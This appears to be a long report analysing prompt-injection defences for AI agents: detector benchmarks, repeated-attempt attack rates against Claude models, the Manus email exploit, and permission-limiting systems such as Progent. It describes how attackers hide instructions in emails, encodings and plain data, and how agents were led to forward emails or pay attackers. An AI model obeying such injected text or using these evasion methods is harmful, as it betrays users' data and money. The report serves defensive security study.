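| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
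| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. PIGuard gave its highest suspicion score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password.

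PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not the attacks that Liu tested. It also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. In τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't, so training on the wording of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs came first on both agent benchmarks. It was not trained on either, but its training data contained injections planted in tool responses, much like those in the benchmarks.

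A team choosing a detector should therefore test it on outputs from its own tools. Published scores may not predict much about its performance on other kinds of text, as two further studies found. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector based on the small model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming. On legal text, it caught nearly all attacks but also blocked legitimate queries. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Protect AI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections with 4.2% false alarms, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

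A large general-purpose model can also act as the detector, but its results depend heavily on the prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four prompts, and the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, while false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. The same study trained a classifier on a model's internal values. At a false alarm rate of 3.5%, it caught 68.2% of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% for the best practical prompt.

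More context about the task doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Liu gave two general models the user's request along with each tool output and asked whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something else. The models caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. *PVDetector* (2026), which is for agents with one defined purpose, instead uses context to look for violations of the agent's policy.

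All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are upper bounds on performance under adaptive attack. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure the result, which favours the detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It sets the threshold once, on ordinary harmless text, and keeps it unchanged for new kinds of attack, which would have exposed Attention Tracker's problem.

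### Ten hostile documents in a million

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for many applications. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million documents, ten of them hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

precision = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At two minutes each, checking them all would take one person about eight working weeks. The detector already catches nine or ten of the ten attacks, and catching all ten every time would hardly change these figures, because almost all the alarms come from harmless documents. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless document in 100,000.

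The 2026 tests are too small to confirm such a rate. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 1,872 harmless tool outputs, but a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.16% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. That rate would produce 1,600 false alarms per million documents.

The same detector is far more useful where attacks are common. If 10,000 of the million documents were hostile, it would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Google's scan of the public web suggests that serious injections are much rarer than that on ordinary pages, but they could be more common in a mailbox under active attack.

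The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the application responds. Users may not notice if it leaves one document out of a search, but they will notice if it stops a payment and calls a person.

### What an imperfect detector is worth

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence and do not recommend abandoning them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also consider detectors worth having as one layer among several.

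A detector makes the attacker work harder. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. That is a small obstacle to someone running an automated search, but it could matter to someone who can send only a few emails before the recipient notices. Success over repeated attempts is therefore a better measure than a single success rate, as Anthropic's tests of Claude also show.

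In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against an attacker that used a language model to rewrite each injection for just six rounds, with the injection's success rate as the only feedback. On agents using GPT-4o mini, this attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI's detector. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, so the fixed test greatly overstated its protection, but it still cut this attacker's success nearly in half. Both detectors also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half.

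PIGuard's protection also depended on how specific the user's request was. The attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user stated the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content. If an employee asks the email assistant to deal with whatever the supplier needs, the attacker can write the injection as an ordinary supplier request that doesn't look like an instruction to an AI system.

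Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found this weakness across the field. Many defences look good because the standard benchmarks rarely require an agent to act on what it reads, so a defence can block outside text with little loss of performance. None of the eight defences they tested gave trustworthy protection while keeping the agent useful and fast.

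The other reason to keep a detector is that its alarms are useful evidence, even when they are too unreliable to justify blocking documents. Suppose the company in the million-document example records the alarms instead of stopping flagged documents, and reviews only the cases where the assistant then tried to contact a new outside address. If one in a thousand flagged harmless documents leads to such an attempt, about ten false alarms remain instead of 10,000. The list would still include nearly every email theft the detector flagged, because the attacker has to get the data out. A person could read it in under an hour.

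This method depends on the alarm and the action being unrelated for harmless documents, which isn't always true. For example, an email that asks someone to send something to a new address may trigger the detector and also lead to a legitimate message. The method also doesn't stop attacks the detector misses, and an attacker who has practised on a downloaded copy may never trigger an alarm on the live system.

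Alarms from failed attacks can still warn a company that someone is attacking it, but the company needs to know whether the detector also detects successful attacks. Most tests don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal signals, scores them separately for this reason.

### The Manus flaw and the timing of a check

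Recording alarms for later review is reasonable only if the review can happen before the harm does. A flaw in Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account, shows the danger of reviewing alarms too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026 how researchers at Salt Labs found the flaw.

The researchers first sent an email with hidden instructions, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the user. But they noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instructions before a safety mechanism interrupted it, so they tried to disguise the next instructions well enough to delay the warning.

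After several attempts, Salt Labs hid a small, harmless test program in an unusual encoding of JavaScript. Manus appears to have been trying to decode the text to display the email. In doing so, it ran the program on a server and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and confirmed that the attack no longer works.

The detector recognised the attack, so a test that counted detections would have scored this as a success. By then, however, a real attacker's program would already have run. A warning at that point can prompt the user to revoke passwords and access tokens, but it can't undo a data leak or a payment.

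It would have been better to check just before Manus ran the code. That check wouldn't have needed to work out what the program did, because displaying an email is no reason to run code from a stranger. Progent applies the same principle to an agent's tool calls. An earlier check on the email's text might not have helped much, because the text was unreadable until decoded.

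## Repeated attempts against a deployed model: the Claude measurements

Salt Labs needed several emails to hijack Manus, so a success rate for a single attempt would have understated the risk. Anthropic publishes success rates for repeated attempts in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new Claude model.

Anthropic's cards cover two main kinds of test. One replays injections people wrote earlier, often against other models. The other uses a program that was trained to attack Claude and makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. A scenario combines an ordinary task for the agent with a harmful action the attacker wants it to take.

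### One, ten and a hundred attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents break rules. It built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from competition attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic used ART to measure how well Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, resisted prompt injections when using tools. The attacks are designed to extract confidential data, give the agent conflicting goals, or make it produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions, such as unauthorised payments.

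The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. Anthropic published one chart for indirect injections alone and another that also covers direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder's figures could come from either.

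If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, well above the reported 63%. One possible reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. As a crude illustration, the third column below shows the results if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

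| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario | Two kinds of scenario | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The two-kinds model fits the three figures closely, but three are too few to confirm it. Attempts may also be correlated because many attacks use the same trick. If a language model has learned to ignore that trick, all variations of it will tend to fail together.

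Under the two-kinds model, 4.7% is an average, and no scenario has that risk. A hundred attempts would almost certainly break an application of the weaker kind but would never break one of the stronger kind. A developer can't tell from the average which kind they have built, so they need to test their own application.

### An attacker trained on the test

ART's attacks are fixed in advance, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In coding environments, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 0.3% of single attempts and 10.0% of the time when allowed 200. The rates for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 17.7% and 70.0%. Both models used extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least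 one of 200 attempts would have succeeded 45% of the time, so the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against the new model. Shade's training therefore covers the test scenarios but not the model it is attacking. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

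The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios Shade broke at least once in 200 attempts. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's prompt injection probes, detectors that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All four models used thinking.

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
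| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of succeeding, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break all 40 scenarios. The original Shade never broke nine of them, but the stronger version left only two unbroken, so not all nine were safe.

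Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the original attacker and the highest against the stronger one. A model's rate therefore depends heavily on how well-trained the attacker is, and a low rate may only mean that nobody has trained a strong enough attacker yet.

The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Like PIGuard, the probes mainly help against an attacker who gets few attempts.

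Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive" because real attackers rarely know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for a company's private assistant, whose tools and system prompt outsiders can't see. It is weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own account and then use only the attack that works.

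### When an older model answers

Most of the coding results reported for Fable 5.1 come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests detect possible hacking. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled. No attacks succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger Shade.

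Fable 5.1 may well be much more resistant than Opus 4.8, but their rates are not directly comparable because the classifier decided which requests each model received. It could have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. The combined rate is the relevant one for users, who get whichever model answers. Here, a safeguard against misuse by the user seems to have made injection by an outsider easier. In principle, an attacker could deliberately include hacking-related text to reach the older model.

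### The newest results with fixed attacks

For fixed attacks, Anthropic now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. In computer use, the agent clicks and types in a graphical interface.

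| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes, but Anthropic understands that the public versions of rival models may have included extra safeguards. If so, the comparison understates Claude's lead.

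The benchmark could favour participating developers in another way. The organisers of a competition behind it give each participating developer the complete attack data on its own models, according to the paper describing that competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). A developer could train its next model on those attacks, and that model might then do better on similar attacks than on new ones.

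Fable 5.1's figures fit the independence formula almost exactly. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. But five successes are too few to show whether some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others.

### Why the cards are hard to compare

Fable 5.1's 0.1% and Opus 4.5's 4.7% come from different benchmarks with different attacks, and the newer results stop at 15 attempts instead of 100. The two figures therefore don't show that Claude became 47 times more resistant in ten months.

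Two versions of the same benchmark can give different results for the same model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's system card gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for Opus 5, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results. The later test also let older models answer some of the requests.

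Opus 4.6 seems more vulnerable in computer use than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every Shade attack in computer use, even over 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 failed 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time over 200, according to VentureBeat, although it resisted all 200 attempts in coding. Anthropic had said after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger attacks, so the higher failure rate may be due more to those attacks than to a decline in the model's resistance.

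Comparisons within one card are more reliable because the models face the same attacks. On that basis, Fable 5.1 is a clear improvement on Fable 5, whose rate on the IPI benchmark was more than six times as high after 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test.

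Some errors affect whole columns of results. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed.

An overall attack success rate can also hide weakness in one interface. After 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of the remaining weakness of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, was also in computer use. For an agent that clicks through websites, the computer-use rate is therefore more relevant than the average.

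### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that in the competition behind ART, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. That is about 3.4% of attempts.

These success rates are per session, and a session can presumably contain several attempts, so they are higher than per-attempt rates. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect injection and 5.7% with direct injection. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% for indirect and 4.2% for direct injection. These figures support reviewers' greater concern about indirect injection, at least for the agents and tasks in the competition.

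A single attempt with the attacks that became ART made the models break the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an injection on one company's model and use it on another's.

Gray Swan has repeated its indirect injection competition several times since late 2025. From one competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 behaviours, with zero to nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. Because the collection contains only successes, its size doesn't show how often attempts failed.

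Scoring rules also vary. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran to test published defences, an injection counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In their automated attacks, the agent only had to complete the attacker's task.

These competitions have mostly tested models in prepared scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty programme that targets production agents, meaning the model and the software that real users run. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. The programme's results should be more useful to a security reviewer than those from prepared scenarios, because an attack on a production agent must get past the surrounding controls as well as the model.

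### The browser tests

Anthropic separately tests its browser products, including Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read and act on web pages. In the Opus 4.5 test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment to write a successful injection. The Fable 5.1 test uses 110 environments with ten attempts in each, and the attacks are ones that testers had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

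Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten environments. Most succeeded after an older model had taken over. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic had earlier reported no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the company might have solved prompt injection for browsers.

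No successes in 1,100 attempts is a good result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, even if the attempts were independent. If an environment that resists one attack tends to resist the other nine, the test is closer to 110 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 2.7%.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks were developed against Opus 4.7, not auto mode. MELON and PIGuard also had perfect scores against fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack usually got past them. Auto mode might resist adaptive attacks much better, since it checks actions as well as text. Testing this would require an attacker that can see when auto mode blocks an attempt and try again.

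A test like this also covers only what its environments contain. It measures whether Claude obeys a hostile page, not whether the browser extension has other flaws, such as the access to local files that Comet once had. An outsider can look for flaws in a browser agent's permissions, its handling of links and its connection to other software, which an injection success rate doesn't measure.

### Reading thousands of outside documents

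An application that reads thousands of outside documents faces one injection attempt for each hostile document among them. The table gives the chance that at least one injection succeeds, calculated with the independence formula. The first rate is Fable 5.1's on the IPI benchmark, and the last is the reported ART rate for Opus 4.5.

| Hostile documents | 0.07% each | 1% each | 4.7% each |
|---|---|---|---|
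| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 38% |
| 100 | 7% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The real chance of at least one success is probably lower, because hostile documents often resemble each other and tend to fail together. At a 0.07% success rate, a thousand hostile documents still produce 0.7 successes on average. If the attempts are related, the successes come in groups, so a company might see none for a year and then several at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

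The low rate also applies only to the attacks in that benchmark. With probes on, the stronger Shade attacks succeeded in 12.80% of coding attempts against Fable 5.1. At that rate, five hostile documents would give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to refine their methods would probably do better against Opus 4.5 than the company's tests suggested. Even at an attack success rate of 0.07%, a company deploying an agent therefore needs safeguards outside the model to limit the harm from a successful attack, as OWASP advises.

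## Limiting actions to the user's task: Progent

One safeguard outside the model is to check each action against what the user asked for. If an employee asks only for a summary of today's email, the assistant has no reason to send a message, so a program can refuse the send call without working out whether any email looked hostile. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as replacing the question "Is this harmful?" with "Does this serve the intended tasks?" An attacker can reword an order to look harmless without changing what the user asked for.

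*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) implements this idea as a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each request separately, the program applies least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

### A policy for one request

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, which are the values the agent passes to it. For the request "summarise today's email", a small policy in simplified notation might be:

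```
# The company's rule for every task
forbid  delete_email

# The rule for this request
allow   read_emails  when { date == "2026-12-05" }
```

A language model writes the second rule after seeing only the employee's request and the list of tools. Progent checks the company's rules first, so a rule for a single task can't override them. It refuses any call that matches no rule.

Suppose one of today's messages contains a hidden order to forward a password-reset email to an outside address:

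1. The agent asks to read today's email. The tool and the date match the allow rule, so Progent lets the call through.
2. The agent reads the hidden order, follows it and calls `send_email`.
3. Progent finds no rule for `send_email` and refuses the call.
4. The agent receives an error message that gives the reason, repeats the employee's request and suggests other tools.
5. The agent writes the summary.

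The injection has still manipulated the agent's model, but the password-reset email stays in the mailbox. The third step doesn't use a model, so an attacker who tried 800 times would be refused every time, as long as the rules stay the same.

### When the rules have to change

Some tasks need permissions that nobody can foresee from the request. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns that it has to post a summary on Slack only after it reads the email. Progent therefore has a model update the policy as the agent works.

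The model first decides whether the agent's latest call might have returned something relevant. At this stage it is given the call but not the result, so an injection can't influence the decision. If the model decides that the result might be relevant, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. A hostile email could now cause it to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

To catch this, Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. Progent applies the update automatically only if no such call exists:

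A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

Here A(policy) is the set of calls a policy allows. An update that limits Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. An update that adds `send_email` fails and needs approval, even if it also removes ten other permissions. Whoever runs the agent can set Progent to accept or refuse all such expansions, decide tool by tool, or ask a person. Shi and colleagues call the guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that permissions can't grow without approval. The solver can't determine whether an expansion is justified, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the approval decisions.

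### The results on AgentDojo and ASB

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. The first, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the agent did what the user or the attacker wanted. The designers did not use a model as the judge because an injection might manipulate the judge too.

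*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers more types of attack than AgentDojo, across ten kinds of agent, but its tasks are simpler. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentDyn* that the average ASB task takes one step and offers three tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

On AgentDojo, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

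Both results come from a configuration that accepts every expansion, as a careless user would, so the solver's check contributed nothing to them. The low rates are due to the rules GPT-4o wrote, mostly the first version, since the AgentDojo rate was already 2.5% with updates switched off. Refusing every expansion brought the rate slightly below 1.0%. It reached zero when a person with good security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

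The AgentDojo figure excludes two attacker goals that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Rules handwritten by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks.

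Progent also helps even when the model resists injections by itself. Attacks on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### The reproduction on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They used the first eight user tasks in three of the four settings and ran the test three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, so that the policy writer would allow it.

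| Setting | Attack succeeds, no defence | Standard attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | User's tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%, 27.1% |

Progent clearly helped, but the 2.6% attack success rate is weak evidence that it withstands adaptive attacks. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the standard one, because the attacker can reuse the standard wording. The adaptive attack tested here did worse on Slack, probably because its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who used the better of the two attacks in each setting would have averaged a 4.8% success rate.

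The number of successful attacks is also small. Calculated from the percentages, the standard attack succeeded against Progent in 17 of 480 attempts and the adaptive one in 13. The results were repeatable across three runs, but all three used the same template, so they don't show how well a different one would work. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, by contrast, could rewrite an injection hundreds of times in response to failures.

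The weak model causes two further problems. In the workspace setting it ignored every injection without a defence, so a third of the test can't show whether Progent blocks attacks. With Progent, it also completed far fewer tasks in the Slack and workspace settings, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities. A stronger model might write better rules, but it would also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their employer, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on this type of defence.

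Ma and colleagues ran a more demanding independent test, using the attacker that had six rounds to improve each injection. Against agents on GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 7.7% of cases with Progent and 52.4% without a defence. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks reached 5.1% against Progent. Progent resisted the attacks much better than the text detectors in the same test, though an attacker who knew the policy and had more rounds might succeed more often.

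### Other ways to infer what the user wants

Task Shield uses a model instead of stored rules. The model extracts every instruction from the user's request, the agent's plans and the tools' output, and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to the user's goals. It scores tool calls the same way, and Task Shield blocks any call whose total score is zero. Forwarding a password-reset email contributes nothing to a summary, so Task Shield should block it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%.

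But the scoring model also reads the attacker's text, and any score above zero lets the action through. An attacker can therefore look for wording that makes the forwarding seem slightly useful. Jia, Qin and colleagues list adaptive attacks among Task Shield's weaknesses but did not test any.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a model writes the rules using only the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as the names of the user's colleagues and folders. The model therefore never sees the attacker's text. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, which don't change during the task. In one test, an email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails".

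Conseca completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 for the same agent without a policy. A model can write a bad rule even without an attacker. In the paper's sample policy, the rationale is to allow replies only to colleagues on a list, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", which would include `anna@work.com.example.net`, an address at a different domain.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) proposes IntentCap, which assigns each part of a permission to one source. The source can be the user's request, workflow instructions such as those in a skill, the tools' definitions, or whatever the agent reads while working. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the body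 of the issue, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, IntentCap's checker refuses the call. The permission also expires after one issue.

A Progent rule that allowed only one named repository would also stop this attack, unless a misled model had copied the attacker's repository into the rule. IntentCap would refuse even in that case.

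Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Separating the sources clearly matters, but replayed events can't show how well a live agent would resist attacks. They leave full attacks, and attempts to get hostile text labelled as the wrong source, to future work.

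### Vague requests

A narrow policy is easy to write when the user names the action. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests, the email determines which permissions the task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe such requests as a fundamental limit of Conseca, whose policy writer does not receive the email. Progent can add permissions after the agent reads the email, but the manager's instructions and an attacker's arrive the same way.

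Ma and colleagues found that Progent kept attack success at or below 11% even when users let outside content determine the whole action. That is far below PIGuard's rate for such requests. The researchers explain that Progent's policies for many of these tasks allow only read-only tools, so an injection can't make the agent change anything. The same restriction can also stop the agent from doing what the manager wanted.

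According to Li and colleagues, AgentDojo largely hides this drawback because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks do. An average task takes seven steps, offers 33 tools and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction. Progent completed far fewer tasks there because its model struggled to set the right permissions for so many tools.

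For the same reason, it is unclear how often Progent would need to ask for approval. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but an agent with more open-ended work would probably need expansions more often, and people might then approve them out of habit.

### Harm within the rules

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question. The policy allows one email to the supplier, but the model has to write the text, so the rule probably doesn't restrict the body. If the attacker controls the supplier's account, an injection could make the assistant include confidential prices in its reply while using the permitted tool and recipient.

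An answer to the user isn't a tool call either, so Progent wouldn't stop the hidden order from putting false bank details in the summary. It also wouldn't have stopped the image request in EchoLeak, so an application with such a policy still needs separate controls on links and images.

Permitted actions can also cause harm when taken together. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox is not, but Conseca checks each action separately. IntentCap's limit on the number of uses would prevent the flood, but not a single damaging message.

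### When the policy writer is misled

Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the policy model, again with every expansion accepted. One told the model to allow all tools, another asked it to permit whatever the attacker's task needed, and the third used an automated attack program. All three raised the success rate only slightly. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker than the solver's guarantee because it depends on GPT-4o recognising the attempts.

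Plain data may mislead the policy writer more effectively. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a notice that listed an attacker's account number but contained no instructions. Progent's update model added a payment to that account in 8 of 80 sessions. The solver would have flagged each one as an expansion, but a person asked to approve it would see a plausible-looking payment and an account number they may not remember.

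### Who said what after a summary

Long conversations create another way to mislead the policy writer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and each time the program inserted the summary as a user message. A system like Progent treats that message as the user's own words.

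The researchers' main example works like this:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which an attacker wrote, lists a different account number as plain data.
3. The conversation reaches its limit, and the summary records both numbers.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent, and Progent derives a policy from the summary.

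That policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote it and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it. When the researchers ran an agent under the GPT-4o policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 simulated sessions. The researchers had changed Progent to write a new policy for each request.

Progent normally writes one policy per session, and a later summary can't replace it. But in a separate test of two-request sessions, agents completed the second task 12% of the time under the first request's policy, compared with 68% when each request got its own. Developers who want long sessions to work therefore have a strong reason to have Progent write a policy for each request.

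Better summaries only partly solve the problem. Recent models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, and the policies then rarely included those details. But the models seldom marked an account number as suspicious when it was written as data. Leaving the number out isn't safe either, because the policy may then allow a payment to any account.

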